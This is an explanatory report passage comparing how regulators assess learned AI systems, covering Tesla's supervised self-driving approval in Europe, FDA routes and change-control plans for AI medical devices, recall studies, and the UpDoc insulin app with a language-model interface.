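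Tesla has far more data from North America, where customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. It reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, any of which could distort the comparison. Suppose, for example, that drivers crash once per million miles in dry weather and three times per million in rain, with or without the system. If 10% of the miles with the system were in rain, compared with 30% of the manual miles, the rates would be 1.2 and 1.6 crashes per million miles. The system would appear to prevent a quarter of crashes even though it prevented none. Weather alone is unlikely to explain Tesla's reported differences, which are larger, but several such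 factors could act together.

The figures also measure the driver and the system together. Tesla argues that judging the system only by how it carries out manoeuvres would misrepresent its safety, because driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over are part of the design. On fixed routes in six European cities, the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of its fixed-route tests. That record may be acceptable with an attentive driver, but it is weak evidence of how safely the network would drive alone.

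RDW has temporarily increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. Explaining the change after a parliamentary discussion on 16 June, it said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". At the US rate, drivers would have had about 11 reported injuries over that distance. RDW does not define "relevant incidents", but the record would be encouraging if the term included every injury crash.

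### Objections and answers

Regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway were concerned about how the system handled speed limits and icy roads, and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" would mislead drivers, according to a Reuters report relayed by EVMagz. Denmark nevertheless granted provisional approval on 10 June. According to ETSC (2026), the Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

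The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, argued in letters to transport ministers in June that no public evidence supported RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety. It pointed to independent research that found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also cited two US investigations, one into cars running red lights and another into failures to warn the driver. In an earlier statement, it had criticised the prospect of a committee approving hands-off driving for the whole EU behind closed doors, based on a single national approval.

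RDW says it did not rely only on the manufacturer's data, and that it can't publish everything because type approval involves commercially sensitive information. It also says the American and European software versions are not comparable. This equally limits what the US investigations and Tesla's North American collision figures can show about European cars. In April RDW described FSD Supervised as safer than other driver assistance systems, thanks to strict driver monitoring, but in its later explanation it softened this to "at least as safe".

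Driver monitoring is central to RDW's case. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel, and the car temporarily locks the system if the driver keeps ignoring warnings. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and the introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". It also acknowledges that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better. The exemption that lets the car start manoeuvres despite signs of inattention is therefore one of the most consequential. In Tesla's North American data, warnings preceded nearly 13 million lane changes, or 2.5% of the total.

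### The EU vote

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, then Belgium and Denmark. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 of the 27 EU member states in late November, after Italy joined. This fits Reuters' description of the Netherlands and "nearly a dozen other countries".

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 member states with 65% of the population. The committee did not vote at two earlier meetings and has moved its next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Germany announced its support in October, and France followed on 4 December. If all 12 countries that have accepted the system vote for it, France and Germany would bring the total to 14, one short of the minimum. A rejection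 would invalidate the national approvals, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

To win votes, Tesla has lowered the speed setting, tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). None of the concessions reported so far requires Tesla to divide its network into modules.

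### How closely did RDW look inside?

The Tesla case shows that an end-to-end system can win type approval in Europe, at least when a human supervises it. The public evidence for the approval consists of measured behaviour and driver monitoring. The approval doesn't show that a European authority would accept the same network without a driver, since at Level 2 the driver is responsible for noticing and correcting the system's mistakes.

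RDW may have examined the network's internal structure in some detail. The approval process outlined by Gouweleeuw and Mostert includes an audit of the whole organisation, an assessment of the safety concept and a final review of that concept after the road tests. Regulation 171 also gives an authority access to the basic design. But RDW's public explanations describe the test runs, the data and the monitoring of drivers, and do not mention how the network reaches its decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency found a way to assess a learned planner or decided it didn't need to.

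The exemption could eventually change the general rules. Gouweleeuw and Mostert explain that an Article 39 approval starts a discussion about adding or amending regulations to accommodate the technology. Japan began a similar discussion about fully automated driving in October 2026, when it proposed that the UN working group identify the problems with end-to-end systems and consider requirements specific to them. Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. If the group adopts such requirements, Regulation 185 will no longer treat all architectures alike.

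## How do medical device rules handle learned software that changes?

Medical device makers have the same trouble with updates as carmakers, because an authority assesses one version of a network and retraining produces another. In the US, a maker can now ask the FDA to authorise a list of future changes along with the device. This works best for software with one narrow job, whether or not it is made of separate parts.

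### Routes to market

Most devices enter the US market by premarket notification, known as 510(k). The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker uses the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted how many devices took each route, covering every entry on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026.

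| Route | Kind of device | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalent to one already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | Novel, low or moderate risk | 40 | 2.5% |
| PMA | High risk | 21 | 1.3% |

Each of the 1,614 entries is an authorisation, so one product can appear several times. Without the repeats, Alshahrani was left with 1,195 devices.

A De Novo device can later serve as a predicate. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through 510(k). This saves later makers work, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that it also lets gaps in the evidence pass down a chain of predicates. For some AI devices, that chain goes back to predicates that contained no AI.

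The EU's four risk classes for medical devices are I, IIa, IIb and III. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that software used to inform diagnosis or treatment is usually at least Class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making Class I the default for medical software. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to qualify for Class I, because software that informs care would still be Class IIa in most situations.

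### How IEC 62304 grades software

Makers in both markets commonly use IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing and maintaining medical software. Its three safety classes depend on the harm a software failure could contribute to, after accounting for safeguards outside the software.

| Class | Worst harm | What the maker must produce |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Requirements, and tests of the software as a whole |
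| B | Non-serious injury | Also an architecture, a division into units, and tests of the units and their integration |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit, and any segregation needed to control risk |

When choosing the class, the maker must assume that the software will fail, as the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, notes in its commentary on the standard. The class therefore doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the software fails.

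An item is any identifiable part of the software, and a unit is an item that the maker chooses not to divide further. Every item inherits the class of the whole unless the maker segregates it and documents why its failure can't affect the critical items. In an infusion pump, for example, a mistake in the code that sets the flow rate could kill the patient, so the software is Class C. If the code that draws usage charts runs on its own processor, the maker may be able to put that code in Class A. A mechanical valve that limits the flow might lower the class of all the software.

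As in aircraft and cars, a maker can segregate a whole network, such as a learned dose calculator, but not parts of one. The standard lets the maker decide how finely to divide the software, so a large network can count as one unit.

Class C requires a detailed design for each unit, which is awkward. The Johner Institute finds this puzzling even for ordinary code, because a design describes how something breaks down into parts, and a unit is whatever the maker has decided not to break down. With a neural network, there is the further problem that nobody can write out the rules it follows, which is the same problem that low-level requirements cause in aviation.

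The IEC standard *Medical device software* (2015) does not cover validation or final release, even for a device that consists entirely of software. A maker could follow every step and still produce a network that reads scans badly, so evidence of accuracy has to come from elsewhere.

Work on a second edition is slow. The working group received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute thought publication might slip to 2029. Until then, the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, remains current. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the draft replaces the three classes with two levels, merging B and C into the upper one, and puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. Makers would then gain less from separating Class B items from Class C items, although a German committee has discussed letting them keep the old distinction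 within the upper level.

### Narrow tasks, but not necessarily modular software

Nearly all AI devices on the market have one main function, such as flagging a suspected bleed on a brain scan or finding polyps during a colonoscopy. For *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, two researchers independently sorted 1,482 listings into five categories by main function and agreed on 96.3% of them before discussion. The categories were broad and the researchers had to pick one for each device, so the agreement shows only that makers usually declare a clear main use.

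Many of these devices run a single network that takes an image and outputs a finding. The maker of a bleed detector doesn't have to build separate modules to outline the skull, measure density and make the diagnosis. Nobody knows how many devices work this way, because the FDA's list gives each authorisation's date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code, but not the device's architecture.

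The debate about self-driving cars tends to merge two separate ideas, that a network is end-to-end and that its function is broad. A bleed detector is end-to-end, but it has a narrow function, a definite input and an answer that specialists can check, so its maker can test the whole network on a few hundred labelled scans. An end-to-end driving network has no such short list of right answers. Medical regulators have been able to accept undivided networks without finding a way to inspect them because the declared use limits what can go wrong and what the maker has to test, much as modules do in a car.

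*AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after release, reports that makers generally lock a learned device to a fixed version after authorisation. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI devices, which keep changing as they learn.

### Why retraining was an obstacle

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A device with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or any major change to its intended use. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, which generally needs a supplement to its approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

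Retraining can easily cross these thresholds. Suppose a hospital's scans show that a bleed detector misses small bleeds in elderly patients, and the maker retrains the network with more such scans. The new version finds more of the small bleeds but may also raise more false alarms in younger patients, so the maker may have to file a new submission for what looks like a routine improvement.

If the network is left unchanged, it gradually loses accuracy as patients, scanners and clinical practice change. Freyer and colleagues report that makers in the EU often sell static models anyway because of the documentation and expense of reassessment. The decline can also go unnoticed because, as *AEGIS* points out, gradual degradation is not a reportable event for the FDA's adverse event database.

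### What goes into a change plan

The FDA proposed its solution, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The section covers devices in general, not only those with AI. It doesn't mention the De Novo route, so the FDA relies on another provision there and may write requirements for the plan into the new classification.

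The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, gives detailed advice on these plans. The advice isn't binding, and plans are optional. A maker that wants one includes it in the device's marketing submission. Each plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. The maker specifies the performance the changed device should reach, whether people or software will apply the change, and whether every customer will get the same version or some sites will get their own. The FDA recommends listing only a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate.

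The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance, and release the update for each change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists some of its contents, such as which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, how the maker will keep test data separate, and when the maker will go back to the old version. The maker must set the acceptance criteria before seeing any results. A traceability table links every planned change to the methods that apply to it, much as an aviation developer links requirements to tests.

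In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the unmodified version, and considers the combined effect of all the changes. It also has to consider how they affect the rest of the device. Without the comparison to the unmodified version, each update in a series could lose a little accuracy and still pass when compared with the one before.

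Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can document an update in its quality system and release it if the change is on the list and the maker has followed the protocol and met its criteria. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk add that a maker who departs from the plan risks having sold an adulterated or misbranded device, which is illegal.

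Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA may allow limited exceptions, such as adding a compatible piece of equipment. Automatic updates are possible in principle, and the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for them. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for a device to learn on its own or for the maker to replace the model without restriction.

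A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a 510(k) could rest on a version that no reviewer had seen.

### Two changes to one imaging system

In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials worked through a hypothetical case. A manufacturer sells an imaging system together with an imaging drug, and learned software analyses the images in real time and highlights possible cancers. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to detect lesions faster, provided that neither sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) nor specificity (the share of healthy tissue it does not flag) falls below a set level.

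The maker collects new images as the protocol requires and retrains the software. The new version processes images 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's. Because the maker listed the change and followed the protocol, it can release the new version without going back to the FDA.

Next, the maker wants to release a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The maker must file a new submission because this change wasn't in the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Two more of the FDA's examples, which Brown and Szewczyk summarise, follow the same pattern.

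| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging system with a drug | Retraining for faster detection | A new drug dose |
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict something new |
| Skin-lesion tool | More smartphones that meet a minimum camera specification | Heat images, or use by patients themselves |

The test for the first change can be surprisingly small. Suppose the authorised software catches 90% of cancers and the plan sets a floor of 85%. The maker wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a version that is only at the floor, and an 80% chance of passing one that is still at 90%. A standard approximation gives the number of confirmed cancers it needs in the test set:

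((1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05)² ≈ 280

With a floor of 88%, the number rises to about 1,550. A few large hospitals could supply either number, whereas Kalra and Paddock estimated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. The medical figures here are invented, but they help explain why medical regulators can let a maker retest a whole network after each change.

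Repeated updates weaken the guarantee. If a maker produced ten retrained versions that performed only at the floor, and tested each on fresh images, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the maker reused the same images instead, developers would gradually learn what suits that particular test. A plan for frequent retraining therefore needs stricter statistics or a steady supply of new data.

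*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a learned device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated under a plan that was part of its De Novo authorisation. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the developers also checked that the new version was not worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

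### Few makers have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for such plans. They identified 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

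The researchers then checked which parts of each plan were public. They found a list of modifications for 90% of plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Where makers said how they would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and 33% on messages in the device's interface. It is hard to tell how ambitious the plans are, because these figures don't include how many cover better accuracy, new scanners or new groups of patients.

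Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and said its causes had not been identified. One plausible cause is that makers have to know before a product goes on sale what they will want to change later. Freyer and colleagues say that this is often impossible for innovative devices, and that US experience shows how much depends on what the regulator will accept. Another possible cause is that many makers find a new 510(k) tolerable. Low uptake is not good evidence that makers don't want to update their models.

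The EU is moving in the same direction. Under the AI Act, a change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the maker defined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, and that its concept of "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the medical device rules. The Commission's 2025 proposal would add change plans to those rules. It was still in the legislative process when Freyer and colleagues assessed it in August 2026.

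### Do the plans favour separable parts?

Some of the paperwork is easier for a maker whose model has separable parts. The maker has to say which parts may change, and show that the performance it didn't mean to alter hasn't got worse. If one network outlines the lung and another classifies what is inside the outline, the maker can list "retrain the classifier" as the change and reuse its evidence about the outlines. Separation also helps with the impact assessment. Five independent yes-or-no changes can produce 32 (2⁵) versions of a device. The FDA doesn't ask for a separate test of each version, but it does ask how the changes affect one another, which is easier to answer if they affect different parts.

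Still, on balance, the plans weaken the preference for modules. The listed changes concern a device's performance, inputs or patients, and they don't have to correspond to components. A maker can retrain the entire network for any of them and then test the complete function against criteria the FDA has already accepted. Before these plans existed, a modular device had an advantage because its maker could more easily argue that a small change wasn't significant. With a plan, the maker of an undivided network can make a significant change without a new submission.

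The plans strengthen the preference for narrow functions. A maker can write acceptance criteria for catching cancers because everyone agrees on what a correct result is. A device that answered any medical question would need criteria for every kind of answer, and almost any retraining could affect all of those answers. Freyer and colleagues make a related criticism of the EU proposal, arguing that change plans can't accommodate open-ended adaptation, such as a diagnostic model that learns continuously or an agent that consults a constantly changing database.

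### Recalls and clinical testing

Whether a plan protects patients depends on how good the original evidence was, since later versions have to match it. A 510(k) doesn't require makers to test a device prospectively on people. Several studies have looked at whether AI devices that weren't tested this way have more problems.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were involved in 109 of the recalls, and 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, they found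 that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

A newer study gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days.

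| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw difference is threefold, but most of it disappeared when Ren and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The estimated risk of recall for devices with no information was 1.39 times that for devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The researchers describe the missing information as an important risk factor, but they required only an 80% probability that a risk was higher, which is a lenient standard.

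Hardware had a much clearer effect. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, which could explain part of their result. They also found that publicly traded companies accounted for 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls, and large companies sell many of the scanners that contain AI.

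An AI device can be recalled for a problem that has nothing to do with its AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software, but its examples include scans that the system lost or sent to multiple patients, which could happen without a neural network. Other recalls were for a weak battery or a faulty locking mechanism.

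The recall data therefore give only moderate support to the view that clearance without clinical testing lets weak AI products through. The data can also miss weak products, because Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls, and a network that slowly gets worse may never lead to a recall. The researchers suggest requiring prospective testing, or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

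## Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

Officially, the FDA has not cleared a generative AI device. Generative AI is software, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, that produces new text, images or other content. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. The FDA does not appear to have authorised one since.

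UpDoc, a California company, nevertheless calls its insulin software the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model, meaning a network trained to produce text. The FDA cleared the software on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Both statements are defensible because UpDoc keeps the conversation with the patient separate from the dose calculation.

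### Inside UpDoc

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. A clinician enters a treatment plan, which includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms, and the software works out the next dose.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists three modular components: a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients and a cloud application. The cloud application consists of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. The cloud application computes the insulin instructions from the parameters the clinician has set. The FDA does not specify which service does this, but the names suggest the Clinical Service.

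The FDA classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and cleared it as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator from Hygieia. UpDoc's maker compared the two devices in its own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter.

| Feature | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data themselves | Keypad | Keypad, chat or voice |
| Use of reported symptoms | None | Can change the dose or lock the system |
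| Glucose target | Fixed range, such as 80–130 mg/dL | The same |
| Largest single change in dose | 20%, or just under 30% for increases in some plans | 20%, unless the clinician sets another limit |
| How often the dose can rise | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |

If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

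UpDoc did no clinical testing. It submitted software tests under IEC 62304, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. Its software documents met the FDA's requirements for a "major level of concern", reflecting the harm a wrong dose could do, and traced the intended use to the software's functions. This evidence suits a calculator because each combination of plan and readings has one correct dose, which a tester can work out by hand.

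The clearance includes a change plan that allows UpDoc to adjust default settings, add insulin products and dosing features, alter the interface and accept data from new sources. Every change must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same inputs must always give the same dose. The plan does not cover replacing the model behind the conversation, so the ordinary rules would apply to that change.

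### How both statements can be true

Neither the FDA's summary nor UpDoc's mentions a language model or generative AI. Both describe voice and chat interfaces, which a company could also build from speech recognition and scripted replies. Readers could not tell from these documents alone that the product contains a language model.

The FDA's definition doesn't settle whether UpDoc is a generative AI device. For a 2024 advisory committee meeting, the agency described a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", DataGuidance reported. The department can argue that UpDoc falls outside this definition because its main output is a dose, fixed rules compute that dose, and a patient can enter all the data by keypad. UpDoc can answer that talking to patients is part of the product's functionality, and its summary lists conversational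 data collection among the key differences from d-Nav. The department may also not have had UpDoc in mind. MedTech Dive quoted UpDoc's chief executive in the same article as the official denial, without mentioning the conflict.

UpDoc is the clearest case so far of a clearance that depends on a modular design. It is comparable to d-Nav because both products calculate doses by similar rules. If a language model had chosen the dose, d-Nav would have been a poor predicate, and UpDoc would probably have needed a De Novo request or a premarket approval, with evidence from patients.

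The design resembles the split braking requirement in cars, but the car's emergency-braking program has its own radar. When UpDoc's calculator gets its data through the conversation, it has no independent information about the patient, so a mistake in either service can reach the patient.

### What the calculator cannot catch

Suppose a treatment plan raises the dose by 10% whenever the average of three fasting readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient taking 30 units has readings of 115, 120 and 125, which average 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the agent hears "a hundred and fifteen" as "a hundred and fifty", the average becomes 131.7 and the dose rises to 33 units. The calculator has worked correctly on a wrong number. (The plan and the readings are invented.)

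UpDoc's limits prevent some of the harm. Under the default setting, one adjustment can't raise the dose above 36 units. Three mistaken increases in a row could raise it to almost 52, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. The app also keeps a log of glucose readings, where a careful patient might notice the error.

A missed symptom could be worse. A patient might mention feeling shaky and sweaty, which are signs of low blood sugar, while talking about breakfast. If the agent records only the breakfast, the system will not lock. UpDoc states that its software only lets patients log symptoms and does not interpret them, but turning free speech into a log entry takes some interpretation. The agent could also misstate the dose to the patient. Reading each value back and showing the dose as fixed text would reduce these risks, but the public documents do not describe either safeguard.

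The risk can at least be measured, because every spoken reading has a right answer. To show with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than one value in 10,000 wrong, UpDoc would need about 30,000 varied test recordings without an error. Even at that rate, 1,000 patients who each reported three values a day would produce about 110 wrong entries a year, most of them harmless. Neither summary gives an error rate for the conversation, but the change plan requires data from new sources to match manually entered values exactly, which is easy for an electronic feed and much harder for speech.

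### When the model writes the clinical content

In other products, the generative model produces the medical finding itself. The medical AI company Aidoc and a subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners are each developing features that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report. Modella AI has a tool that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has given all of these its breakthrough designation.

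The FDA grants that designation to devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. The maker does not yet have to prove that the device works. It gets more contact with the agency during development and priority when the review begins, but it cannot sell the device until the FDA authorises it under the usual standard. The designations are therefore consistent with the department's statement that it has authorised no generative device.

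Drafted reports are much harder to test than insulin doses. A report can omit a nodule, place it in the wrong lung, describe a fracture that isn't there or mention a change from an earlier scan that the model never received. Two radiologists can write different reports that are both correct, so a tester can't simply compare the draft with an answer key. Experts have to judge each draft and decide which errors matter.

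A developer could make the product more like UpDoc by using narrow, separately tested detectors to read the image and a language model only to phrase their findings. The report would then leave out anything that had no detector. Without this design, the main safeguard is the radiologist who signs the report. Radiologists may check less carefully as the drafts improve, much as drivers do in Level 2 cars.

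### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it should assess such products. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes.

The law firm Covington says in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. It notes that after the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices, the first change plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress and the agency formalised them. Policy therefore grew out of individual decisions. Something similar could happen with generative AI devices, since later makers can now cite UpDoc as a predicate.

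The paper proposes placing each generative function on a grid with two axes. The first axis is what the function does, and Lenz (2026) lists its four levels in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains what a blood test measures |
| Action-directing | Tells a patient to take more insulin |
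| Action-taking with a clinician's supervision | Orders a scan while a clinician oversees it |
| Fully autonomous | Changes the settings of an insulin pump by itself |

The second axis is how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, and the FDA could ask for more evidence where risk is higher. Covington notes that the agency has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

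UpDoc shows why the boundary of a "function" matters. The complete product directs patients to take a dose, and a wrong dose can cause severe harm. The conversation alone mostly collects and passes on information. A reviewer assessing it separately might assign it a lower level of activity, although a wrongly recorded reading could still do serious harm. A modular design could therefore still reduce the evidence a maker needs, as it does under the integrity levels for aircraft and cars.

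### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a competency assessment for reviewing generative AI devices before they are sold. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying the idea is "inspired, at a high level," by how human clinicians are credentialed. Doctors study, pass exams, work under supervision and face re-evaluation. Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA is looking beyond its usual methods because it developed them for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs", whereas a generative device can receive almost any question and answer it in many ways.

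The assessment would have two stages. In benchmarking, the maker runs the device on reusable test sets that measure its clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and ability to generalise. In clinical confirmation, the maker checks how it performs with real patients and in clinical work. Lenz lists several methods, including tests on past patient data, conversations with standardised patients, review by clinicians, prospective studies, and shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases without influencing anyone's care.

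Lenz, a device regulation specialist, considers this essentially verification and validation under new names. She also points out that the paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. A maker needs those requirements before testing because it is supposed to derive its pass marks from them. Aviation developers have a similar problem with the detailed requirements for a neural network, but here it affects the whole product.

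The comparison with doctors also has limits. An exam tests a small part of what a doctor knows, and examiners can assume much about the rest because candidates have similar educations and ordinary human abilities. A model could pass the same exam and then fail at something no doctor would get wrong, so it needs broader testing than a human candidate.

### Would the FDA look inside?

Under the paper's approach, the maker would have to evaluate the finished device. Evaluating only the foundation model inside it (a large general model that other companies build on) would not be enough. This is closer to how the Dutch authority publicly justified approving Tesla's system than to how UpDoc won its clearance. A company could use one undivided model to draft X-ray reports and win authorisation by showing that the reports are good enough, without separating the reading of the image from the writing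 of the report.

Such evidence is practical to gather for one task. By the usual calculation, a maker could show a serious-error rate below one in 1,000 with about 3,000 reports, all free of serious errors. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each report, checking them all would take 500 hours. Each additional task, type of scan or group of patients adds to this work.

The FDA does propose one arrangement for a component, under which a foundation model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the agency. Device makers could refer to this "device master file" with permission. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to the way the FDA can learn what a drug's gel capsule is made of when the capsule's manufacturer wants to keep the recipe secret. The arrangement resembles separate certification of a supplier's part, but Applied Clinical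 Trials (2026) explains that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

Device makers would also have to deal with suppliers' model updates, which could suddenly change how a device behaves. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls device makers could use to detect these updates and respond to them.

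The most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. This could catch the gradual decline that existing adverse event reports tend to miss, but some patients would use the device while its safety was less certain. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

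The paper discusses agents separately, defining them as systems that plan and carry out several steps or use external tools. The FDA proposes no special rules for them. It notes that some would count as medical devices, depending on what they do, and asks whether these need extra evaluation and oversight.

### The response

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the more detailed was *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber supports the two axes for thinking about risk but doesn't want the grid to become a new de facto classification system. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt makers to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. EASA's remark about applicants turning to rule-based AI gives this concern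 some support.

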